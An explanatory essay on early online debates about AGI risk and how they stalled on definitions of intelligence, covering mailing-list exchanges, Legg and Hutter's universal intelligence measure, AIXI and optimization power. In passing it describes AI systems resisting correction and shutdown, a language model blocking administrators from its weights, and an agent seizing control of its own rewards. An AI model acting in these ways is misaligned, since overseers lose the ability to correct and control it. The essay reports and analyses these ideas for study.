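# Why early online debates about AGI risk so often stalled on definitions of intelligence

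## The forums, the people and the test for a dispute about words

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed threshold for how wide the range must be. From the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, most arguments about whether such a machine would be dangerous took place on public mailing lists, blogs and forums. Much of the debate was about what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Many threads that began with a forecast about AGI turned into arguments about the word "intelligence". Such an exchange is a definitional stall if it moves from a claim about risk to the meaning of "intelligence" and ends without the argument changing any prediction.

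### Hawking on the Extropians list, September 2001

In an interview that the German newsmagazine Focus released on 1 September 2001, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that computers double their performance every 18 months and that "the danger is real" of their developing intelligence. According to the news report *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (2001), he proposed that people improve themselves through genetic engineering. The story reached the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, the next day. In *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, J. R. Molloy (2001) dismissed it as "the myth of the monstrous machine". Yet he expected machines to evolve too quickly for genetic engineering to keep up.

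The inventor Ray Kurzweil had replied to Hawking that people could shape "strong AI" to reflect human values. Molloy used "strong AI" to mean a machine that could compete with humans and quickly evolve beyond them. On 6 September Molloy objected that shaping such a machine to human values would turn it into "weak AI", and added "human values" to a list of "useless hypotheses" that closed every message. Mike Lorrey (2001) replied in the same thread that an IQ of over 1000 would not determine an entity's values, and that those values would decide whether humans saw it as malignant or benign. Molloy answered that "pure intelligence" is uncorrupted by values, and offered a pocket calculator that never makes mistakes as a model.

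Russell Blackford (2001) then noticed that Molloy was redefining the terms, and asked what would motivate such a mind to solve problems if it had no values. On 10 September Molloy responded with a definition borrowed from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, that intelligence is the ability to solve problems and answer questions. Molloy wrote that if Blackford simply took this as a definition instead of a value judgment, "the positional disparity dissolves". A few hours later Molloy (2001), in *Working Definition of Intelligence*, repeated the definition and explained that it referred to the AI Hawking had warned about.

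Blackford's question did get an answer, but it did not come from the definition. Molloy had also made a claim about how machines behave, that nothing intrinsic motivates an AI and that without outside input it sits "like a supercomputer on idle", and had called Hawking's picture of AI opposing human intelligence "preposterous". By 14 September Molloy had reversed this position, citing the attacks of 11 September and writing that the intelligence computers develop "opposes human intelligence for good reason". Robert Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, quoted that passage before asking for an end to the "handwaving". News of the attacks, rather than the discussion of the word, had changed Molloy's view. The following January, Molloy (2002), in *Re: intelligence*, was still defending the same definition, and the list of useless hypotheses by then included "malevolent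 AI".

### Where people argued

The Extropy Institute, a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, launched the Extropians list in the 1990s. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, its archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 256,000 messages over 20 years with the successor list included. Subscribers discussed Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality and politics as well as AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the list's "sparkles of concentrated future shock" but complained that it had too little about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He set up a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human minds, "as fast as possible". He barred philosophy, ethics and the question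 of whether a future is desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss those back to Extropians.

Yudkowsky's next list was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". The name comes from his scale of how startling a future technology is, with superintelligence near the top. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. One early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that an important topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, that Yudkowsky argued for dangerous, and that some subscribers were never persuaded. SL4 was not very welcoming to beginners. Yudkowsky explained in a February 2002 announcement, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics", and SL4's chat page offered the chat room as a "sometimes newbie-friendly" alternative.

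Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, says he started his AGI list in 2004, along with a separate list about the Singularity. The AGI list ran on the commercial service Listbox and drew people who were designing AGI systems or hoped to. It also carried notices for the AGI conferences, including AGI-16 in 2016. Developers on the list could use a definition of intelligence as a specification, a practical use it lacked on Extropians.

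Two blogs took over much of the discussion of risk. Overcoming Bias began in late 2006, with the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. In 2008 the two held a long debate there on whether one AI project could suddenly get ahead of the rest of the world, which they and colleagues later collected as a book. LessWrong followed in 2009. The programmer Wei Dai recommended it to subscribers of an older list in *everything-list and the Singularity*, quoting its description of itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The site's common vocabulary came from Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, which include his advice on arguments about words.

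### The people and the argument about risk

A few people appear repeatedly across these venues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). He became the best-known advocate of the view that AGI is dangerous by default. Hanson accepted that machines would transform the economy but doubted that a single project would pull far ahead. Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, wanted to build AGI and helped run the conferences. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideal learning agents, co-chaired the conference series with Goertzel. Shane Legg worked with Hutter at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and later co-founded DeepMind. Richard Loosemore, who came to AI from cognitive science,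 disputed the account of machine goals behind the warnings. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, devised his own measure of intelligence and argued with Yudkowsky about how to make AI safe.

The argument they were debating runs roughly as follows. An AI as good as its makers at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same. This feedback loop is known as an intelligence explosion, or "foom" when it is fast and confined to one project. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim that Lorrey's remark about IQ anticipated and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. So a system could become far more capable than people while pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly, and it would have reason to take resources and resist correction. Unless somebody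 solved alignment first, humanity could permanently lose control.

Each step refers to intelligence or to something near it, and at each step a critic could fairly ask what the word meant.

### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 35 definitions from psychologists, 18 from AI researchers and 18 collective definitions, mostly from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies. Legg and Hutter believed it was the largest referenced collection.

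Some of the definitions contradict each other. Anne Anastasi held that intelligence "is not a single, unitary ability", while Arthur Jensen called it a general factor running through all types of performance. Edwin Boring said it is whatever intelligence tests measure. Among the AI researchers, Marvin Minsky defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems" and Roger Schank as "getting better over time". A chess program that plays superbly but never learns is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's.

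Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions "actually say the same thing but in different words". They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these in their proposal that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They conceded that no definition is objectively correct, but defended theirs as concise, precise and general. It was also the informal version of their universal intelligence measure, a formula for an agent's average success over all computable environments.

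The list gives this synthesis uneven support. The word "goal" or a compound of it appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, two of the 35 by psychologists, and none of the 18 collective ones. Twelve of the collective definitions mention learning, which Legg and Hutter's sentence leaves out because, they reasoned, an agent could hardly succeed so widely without it. Their common core is thus a fair summary of how people in their own field had come to talk. A newcomer to a mailing list who had the dictionary sense in mind could use the same word as Legg but mean the capacity to learn and understand, with no thought of goals.

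### Banning the word

In *Disputing Definitions* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound to show how arguments over definitions go astray. He presents it as a dialogue between two men, Albert and Barry, who at first both talk about the forest. Albert points to the vibrations in the air and Barry to the lack of anyone to hear them. They trade insults, after which neither can back down without losing face, and each declares himself right "by definition". When Albert brings up the sound files that a microphone can record in an empty room, he is arguing about how the word is used and no longer about trees, a shift that Yudkowsky thinks usually goes unnoticed. They finally consult a dictionary, which lists both meanings. They never disagree about what happened in the forest. Yudkowsky suggests that if someone had asked them beforehand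 which meaning to adopt, neither would have cared, and Barry would have flipped a coin.

The remedy takes its name from the party game Taboo, in which players must describe a thing without using its name or the obvious related words. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) has Albert and Barry stop using the word "sound". Albert then says that the tree made acoustic vibrations, Barry says that it caused no auditory experience, and both are right. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an argument about whether Socrates is human, in which Albert means that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock and Barry means that he will not. Banning "human" exposes their disagreement but does not resolve it, because they expect different things to happen.

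The same exercise can expose a false agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists, if asked, would predict AI within thirty years, and that they would congratulate one another on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term "AI", they might find "quite a conflict of expectations". He also pointed to Legg's collection as evidence.

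Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, applied the method to the AI debate. He started from Legg and Hutter's definition but objected that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more settings, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. So he divided the ability to achieve goals by the resources used, and arrived at "efficient cross-domain optimization". He wrote that readers could substitute that phrase wherever he used "intelligence" afterwards, and that their own preferred definitions would make no difference to his claims.

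That was an improvement, though it did not go as far as Yudkowsky had asked. His rule was to describe outward observables and inner mechanisms without coining a replacement word. "Optimization" is a replacement word, and it implies a theory that the system has goals and pushes the world toward them. A critic such as Molloy, who at first thought a powerful problem-solver would sit idle until someone used it, could accept the new word and still deny that it described any system people were likely to build.

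The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) stated the method most carefully, in *Verbal Disputes*. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression in it means. To test for this, the parties stop using the expression and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where that disagreement was part of the original dispute. The original dispute was substantive if they find one, and probably verbal if they don't. For questions of the form "What is X?" he recommends replacing X with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition, and asking what the two sides still disagree about. In this debate, intelligence₁ might be the ability to solve problems and answer questions (Molloy's definition), and intelligence₂ the ability to achieve goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter's). The risk argument depends on intelligence₂,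 and whether a machine with a great deal of intelligence₁ would also have intelligence₂ is a question about machines.

Chalmers makes an exception for a few very basic words, including "ought" and "conscious". People who give up one of these words and its synonyms may have no simpler words for stating their disagreement, even though it is real. Yudkowsky's rule has no such exception. The difference matters when a thread turns to whether a machine could really understand anything, or would see that it ought to treat people well.

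Some disputes also survive the ban because people care what a word will mean. Astronomers who argued over whether Pluto is a planet agreed about Pluto itself but disagreed about which use of "planet" would best serve science and the public. Chalmers regards such questions as substantive. Words like "torture" carry legal and moral consequences, so it matters what falls under them. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, reaches a related conclusion more technically, finding no strict logical relation between a dispute's being merely verbal and its lacking substance. Calling an argument verbal therefore explains how it arose but doesn't settle whether it was worth having.

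The thread about Hawking had elements of all these. The dispute over whether an AI with values counts as "strong" or "weak" was verbal, as Blackford had noticed. Molloy also used "intelligence" as a term of honor, and said that if humans came to fear "pure intelligence", Molloy would "take the side of the pure AI". That is a view about what deserves the name and the loyalty that goes with it. Two factual questions remained: whether values would make a machine worse at solving problems, as Molloy held and Blackford doubted, and whether a machine without values would do something nobody had asked for.

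The last of these was the crux, meaning a question of fact whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Molloy's own premises also lent Hawking's side some support on it. Molloy wrote that an AI does nothing "without input from an external operant", but explained in the same message that developers make systems more intelligent because that makes them more useful, and that a system earning ten million dollars is worth twice one earning five. So somebody would supply the input and set the machine to work on goals. The participants needed to argue about whether those goals could go wrong, but they hardly discussed it.

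### How common the pattern was

In each exchange examined below, someone stated or defended a particular notion of intelligence during a discussion of a claim about AGI, and enough messages survive to follow both sides. These exchanges can show how an argument moved from a forecast to the meaning of a word, and what disagreement remained without that word. They can't show how often this happened, because threads that never touched on definitions were excluded. That early debates stalled "so often" is an impression from reading the archives, and nobody appears to have published a count. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* has keyword tags and labeled clusters of similar messages, which make it easier to find arguments about intelligence. To count how many stalled, someone would still have to read the threads and note whether any forecast had changed by the end.

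## Intelligence as success at goals, and the objection that this is circular

Before Legg and Hutter defined intelligence by success at goals, Goertzel had brought a similar idea to the mailing lists. His 1993 book *The Structure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". The definition doesn't mention brains, consciousness or human skills, so it can apply to a machine as easily as to a person. The argument about risk depends on this kind of definition, under which people who get in an intelligent system's way are part of its environment.

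### From a forecast to a definition

Goertzel's wording came up on the Extropians list in January 2002, while Molloy was still defending intelligence as problem-solving. Colin Hales had proposed a definition based on recognizing novelty and learning from it. Goertzel (2002), in *intelligence*, preferred his own and thought that a mathematical account of complexity would make it rigorous, but he warned that such accounts rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines", idealized computers that can run any program. Hales replied the same day that he had not considered measurability, and that AI would need a standard for calibrating machines. He added that a program monitoring a tank farm in Siberia should not have inappropriate goals. He was thinking about how to tailor an AI to its job, though the remark is close to a worry about alignment. He then quoted two dictionary entries.

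The definition met stronger opposition in April 2007. On Goertzel's Singularity list, Joshua Fox asked AGI builders what evidence they had that their designs would work. Goertzel answered that his team had no proof for its system, Novamente, only mathematical conjectures that looked plausible, and he compared the team's confidence with that of the Wright brothers before they flew. When it was suggested that the real bottleneck was the lack of a definition of AGI, he called this a "red herring", since one could play for hours with the difference between a cup and a bowl. Mike Tintner disagreed, writing that a definition sets concrete challenges, such as building a robot that could learn soccer and then pick up hockey and basketball in the same way.

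So Goertzel went back to his 1993 sentence. He conceded that truly general intelligence in this sense would need infinite computing resources, and that a practical version would have to name particular goals and environments, such as getting good grades at online universities. Fox had asked for a forecast and the grounds for it, but Loosemore's reply to Goertzel dealt only with the definition.

### Loosemore's challenge

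His argument has four steps:

1. Goertzel's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, explains intelligence by means of goals.
2. Only an intelligence can tell what counts as a goal. Nobody can formalize "getting good grades" objectively, because it would take an entire intelligence to say what the phrase covers.
3. "Goal" therefore means whatever an intelligent system would subjectively classify as a goal.
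4. The definition of intelligence thus contains intelligence, and one might as well say that intelligence is whatever an intelligent system would classify as intelligence.

On 25 April, Loosemore pressed another subscriber to the AGI list for a definition of intelligence that did not depend closely on human intelligence. The next day he argued that every candidate failed for one of three reasons. Some were circular because they contained a term that an intelligence had to interpret. Others were so broad that an algorithm that optimized "ANYTHING WHATSOEVER" would qualify. Hutter's was a pure formalism, which he saw no basis for comparing with anything in the real world, and he likened it to defining a unicorn in terms of measure theory. In his view, scientists may extend the ordinary meaning of a word, as they did with "gravity", but they never "make a mockery" of it. He refused to argue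 further until somebody produced a definition without these faults.

Wang replied on 15 May. He agreed that it takes intelligence to recognize a goal, but argued that people create all their concepts, so every meaningful definition would be circular by Loosemore's standard. He thought "goal" was still a much simpler and clearer concept than "intelligence", so using it made a definition far less circular than using "intelligence" itself. Wang agreed with Loosemore about breadth. He wrote that if all computers are already intelligent, the label "AI" contributes nothing, and he denied that a thermostat is intelligent. He thought Loosemore had mixed up two complaints about formalism. In Wang's view, Hutter had made the connection between his mathematics and computer systems quite clear, and everyday usage is too messy for any clear definition to match it. Wang thought it was fairer to criticize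 the assumption of unlimited resources, which was why he preferred his own definition, centered on adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

He also proposed that a good definition should be clear, simple, instructive and close to the common usage of the word. Because these criteria often conflict, he recommended balancing them. Goertzel's definition is simple and close to common usage but leaves "complex" vague, while Hutter's mathematical definition is clearer but less simple, less instructive and further from common usage.

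Wang wanted a definition that would guide research and help in judging other people's work. Someone worried about risk would also need the definition to help predict what a machine that scores high on it will do. Neither Loosemore nor Wang raised this requirement. Tintner replied that the task was to define two kinds of intelligence, and the discussion turned to psychology.

### Where the circularity argument fails

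Loosemore argued that because only an intelligence can recognize a goal, a goal is whatever an intelligence recognizes as one. This does not follow. It may take a geologist to recognize a meteorite, but a meteorite is a rock that fell from space whether or not anybody recognizes it. Loosemore would also have to show that goals, unlike meteorites, exist only in somebody's interpretation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked on this question since the early 1970s. He described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what furthers its goals. *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to attribute beliefs in this way. On a realist view, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about his insides,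 like whether he has a virus. On the rival view, it is more like whether he has style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Loosemore in effect took the second view of goals.

Dennett's own position combines elements of both. In *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict human movements by physics alone and never think of anyone as having beliefs. He argues that they would miss "something perfectly objective", the patterns in human behavior that only the intentional stance can describe and that support predictions. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues similarly that when we explain an animal's action by saying it wanted food, we group that action with others that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected.

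Not every pattern is useful. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares an object's center of gravity with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Both are abstract points that anyone could define, but only centers of gravity are useful in science.

A student's goal of getting good grades is the same kind of thing as a center of gravity. Someone who attributes it to her can predict that she will look for the readings online if the library closes, and whether that prediction is correct does not depend on what the observer thinks. A simple program could check whether she achieved the goal by reading her transcript, but it would also count a student who had bribed the examiner. Loosemore was right that ruling out all such cases takes a great deal of judgment. The difficulty is in writing down what people want, which is a large part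 of the alignment problem, and it does not make intelligence part of the meaning of "goal".

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) revives the premise about interpretation in a more careful form. It argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, any system with outputs would have goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° would have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock would have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. The paper cites a classical result from research on inferring rewards from behavior, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. It treats the choice of principle as arbitrary, though it mentions predictive power, following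 Dennett, as one way to make it.

The thermostat and the rock differ in whether attributing a goal to them helps us predict what they do. If we assume that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window. The rock's supposed goal lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from an ordinary description of the rock.

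Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a harder problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues under which a system is more goal-directed the better its behavior can be predicted by assuming that it is optimizing something. By this measure, a mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese is fully directed at cheese, and one that wanders at random is not directed at it at all. They object that this confuses having a goal with being able to reach it, since a mouse that wants cheese but is hopeless at getting it might look just like one with no interest in cheese.

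This is a better version of the circularity objection than Loosemore's, because it shows that observers who watch only behavior must estimate goals and competence together. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy, which is to test what a system can do in controlled conditions and then see how much of that ability it uses for the task in question. They remain unconvinced that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be described more finely (this piece of cheese rather than any cheese) and partly because the calculations become intractable when several agents predict one another.

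Still, needing a frame is different from being circular, because neither a boundary around a system nor a record of successful predictions presupposes a notion of intelligence. The argument about risk depends on the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to stop administrators from gaining access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The administrators need to know whether it would keep blocking them if they tried another route, and they can find that out without deciding whether it "really" wants anything.

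### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter used the kind of mathematics Loosemore distrusted to answer his complaint that goal-based definitions admit any optimizer. They published short versions of their measure in 2005 and 2006, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) set it out in full.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many come up heads. Always guessing one head works best with fair coins, but a cleverer agent would keep count in case the coins are biased. Legg and Hutter used reward in place of the goal because a tester cannot assume that every agent understands instructions, and they compared the method to training an animal with treats.

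The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history |
| E | The set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1 |
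| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal Turing machine, the "reference machine" |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of program |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the weighted rewards |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

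There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all carry equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a longer polynomial also fits and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry the most weight.

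The formula treats breadth, which Loosemore worried about, as a matter of degree, so a system that optimizes only one thing gets a very low score rather than zero. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very well at chess. But describing chess takes a fairly long program, so the formula gives it little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter reasoned that it would rank below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one.

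The measure derives from AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its prior, meaning its degrees of belief before it has any evidence. It discards environments that conflict with what it observes, works out every possible future under those that remain, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI, as long as AIXI and the test use the same reference machine.

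### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. On a certain reference machine, the shortest description of the first takes 3 bits and the second's takes 10, so their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and agent B's is 0.6 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

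| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First environment 3 bits, second 10 bits | 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.113 | 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.076 |
| First environment 10 bits, second 3 bits | 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.013 | 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.95 ≈ 0.119 |

A wins on the original machine. B's near-perfect result in the second environment adds less than 0.001 to its total. On another reference machine, the two code lengths might be swapped, so that the second environment has the short code and the first has the long one. B would then win by a wide margin, although neither agent had changed. Two people who used different machines could agree on all four expected rewards and still argue about which agent was more intelligent. By Chalmers's test, their dispute would be verbal.

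The ranking can flip only because each agent does better than the other in some environments. An agent that did better in every environment would rank higher on any machine. Real systems are unlikely to have such a consistent advantage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others.

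Legg and Hutter knew about the problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. They expected the change to matter little when the agents were highly intelligent and the machines were simple, but acknowledged that it could alter the relative intelligence of agents and that nobody had found an elegant solution. In the example, a difference of seven bits was enough to do this, because it multiplies or divides a weight by 128.

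Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the distortion can be almost total. For any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's intelligence is half its expected reward in that environment, plus an amount as small as you like. Hibbard's machine gives the favored environment the one-bit program "1", which has a weight of one half. Programs for all other environments must begin with a long string of zeros, so together they carry almost no weight. If the favored environment is chess, the measure is little more than a chess rating, and it gives a very high score to Deep Blue, a single-minded optimizer like Loosemore's.

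Giving environments equal weight does not help either. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and weighted all those with the same number of states equally. In that collection, the past contains no information about the future, and every agent gets the same score. A useful measure therefore has to favor some environments over others. Hibbard suggested writing environments as programs in an ordinary language with numerical variables, to make them resemble the physical world, and setting upper and lower limits on program length. He also questioned the preference for short programs, which makes sense when an agent is guessing about its environment but less obviously when a tester is choosing environments, since longer programs pose harder problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise endorses the link between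 intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Hutter later helped show that the problem also affects AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed what they called a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a very high weight. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from doing so, and because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep getting a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

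AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is built with one reference machine and tested with another. On some reference machines, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". They pointed out that requiring short translators between machines would not solve the problem, because someone must still choose the machine to translate to and from.

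Pure prediction is much less fragile. A predictor sees what happens next whether or not it guessed correctly, and as Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains, changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors when the sequence is computable and deterministic. That number may still be large. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the constants in one such guarantee grow exponentially with the length of the translator. An agent has a further problem because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration helps, but Leike and Hutter warned that exploring enough to guarantee eventual success can mean taking actions the agent itself expects to be disastrous.

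Nobody has yet found a natural reference machine, so Goertzel's 2002 remark about slippery universal Turing machines has held up well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that a class of machines that permits arbitrary weights cannot be especially suitable for learning, but leaves open whether any other class is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the choice of machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same.

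### Why nobody can compute the score

Even after choosing a machine, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for an environment, but confirming that one is the shortest would require checking what all the shorter ones do. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. AIXI has the same problem. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because a computer can only produce successive approximations of its choices.

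Legg and Hutter did not regard this as a fault in a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. A definition based on particular tests would let through sequences designed to pass them. Legg and Hutter proposed to estimate Υ by testing agents on a large sample of environments, using a complexity measure that also counts running time and is therefore computable. But any such test also needs a reference machine, so approximating Υ does not remove the problem of how to weight the environments.

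They also rejected Wang's objection about resources. If limited computing power is an unavoidable fact, they argued, there is no need to put it in the definition, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that the measure ignores the agent's own computation, while Hutter's bounded version of AIXI limits both the length of candidate programs and the time they may take at each step. Either choice is defensible in a definition, but a forecast needs to account for computing limits, because much of the dispute between the two sides was about what a machine can do with the computers people actually have.

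### What the formula settled

Legg and Hutter showed that one can define success at goals without using the word "intelligence" or referring to any human trait. The formula itself avoids the circularity Loosemore objected to, because each environment includes a rule for assigning rewards that a program can apply. His complaint that he could not compare the formalism with ordinary usage was too strong, since the formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. But the complaint has some merit for real systems, because nobody can compute their scores.

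The formula does not determine which environments should count. But the argument about risk does not require a universal ranking, only an assessment of how well a system would do at particular things, such as acquiring money, writing software or evading attempts to shut it down. People can disagree about those abilities and test them without agreeing on a reference machine. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues that discussion of AGI should not wait for a precise definition, noting that people discussed self-driving cars seriously before anyone had precisely defined the term.

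A high score also doesn't show what a machine would pursue outside a test. It means that the agent can earn whatever reward an environment offers, and in the real world somebody has to decide what the reward will be. Legg and Hutter admitted that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents and that reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment". They wrote that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to interpret that state, but for convenience they treated this system as part of the environment. They also noted that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, and suggested that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

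## Intelligence as hitting improbable targets

Legg and Hutter's formula averages an agent's success over infinitely many imaginary environments. Yudkowsky proposed starting from a single real outcome and calculating how unlikely it was that chance would produce one at least as good. He called this measure optimization power, and it was part of a longer effort to discuss dangerous machines without relying on the word "intelligence".

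### Why Yudkowsky changed his vocabulary

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a safe AI should aim for, includes a "misleading terminology alert". Yudkowsky was still calling the machine an "Artificial Intelligence" or "superintelligence", but wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process is anything that steers outcomes toward a narrow target. The term covers natural selection, which has no mind, as well as human engineers, and it lacks the human associations of "intelligence". By 2008 a commenter on his blog could abbreviate "Really Powerful Optimization Process" to "RPOP" without explanation.

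In *Optimization*, a blog post of 13 September, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that people would soon ask him, "Ah, but what do you mean by 'intelligence'?" He answered that the notion of a powerful optimization process is enough to discuss whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine hacks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out humanity, he argued, "you are still dead", even if you insist that it is mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent". An AI with very little ability to steer the future could not do much harm or good, whatever anyone called it.

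Defining intelligence as the ability to hit improbable targets deals with one kind of stalled debate, in which people expect the same events but disagree about whether a machine can really think. It does not help in a debate with someone who doubts that anyone will build a machine that can hit such targets. Some critics also complained that the vocabulary assumes a dangerous machine from the start.

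A commenter asked whether it made sense to credit optimization power to any one thing, since a man who builds a car depends on the society around him. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than "optimizers". Producing a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science.

### How to calculate optimization power

The September post uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of the vehicles would be worse than a Corolla. Its designers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space, though not the smallest, because faster and safer cars are possible.

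Yudkowsky returned to the calculation on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It has five steps:

1. List all the possible outcomes.
2. Rank them by the preferences of the process itself.
3. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred.
4. Divide this by the total number of outcomes.
5. Take the base-2 logarithm and reverse its sign.

As a formula, with x for the outcome that occurred:

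optimization power of x = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. If there are infinitely many outcomes, counting is impossible, and someone has to choose a "measure", a rule that assigns a weight to each region of the space of outcomes.

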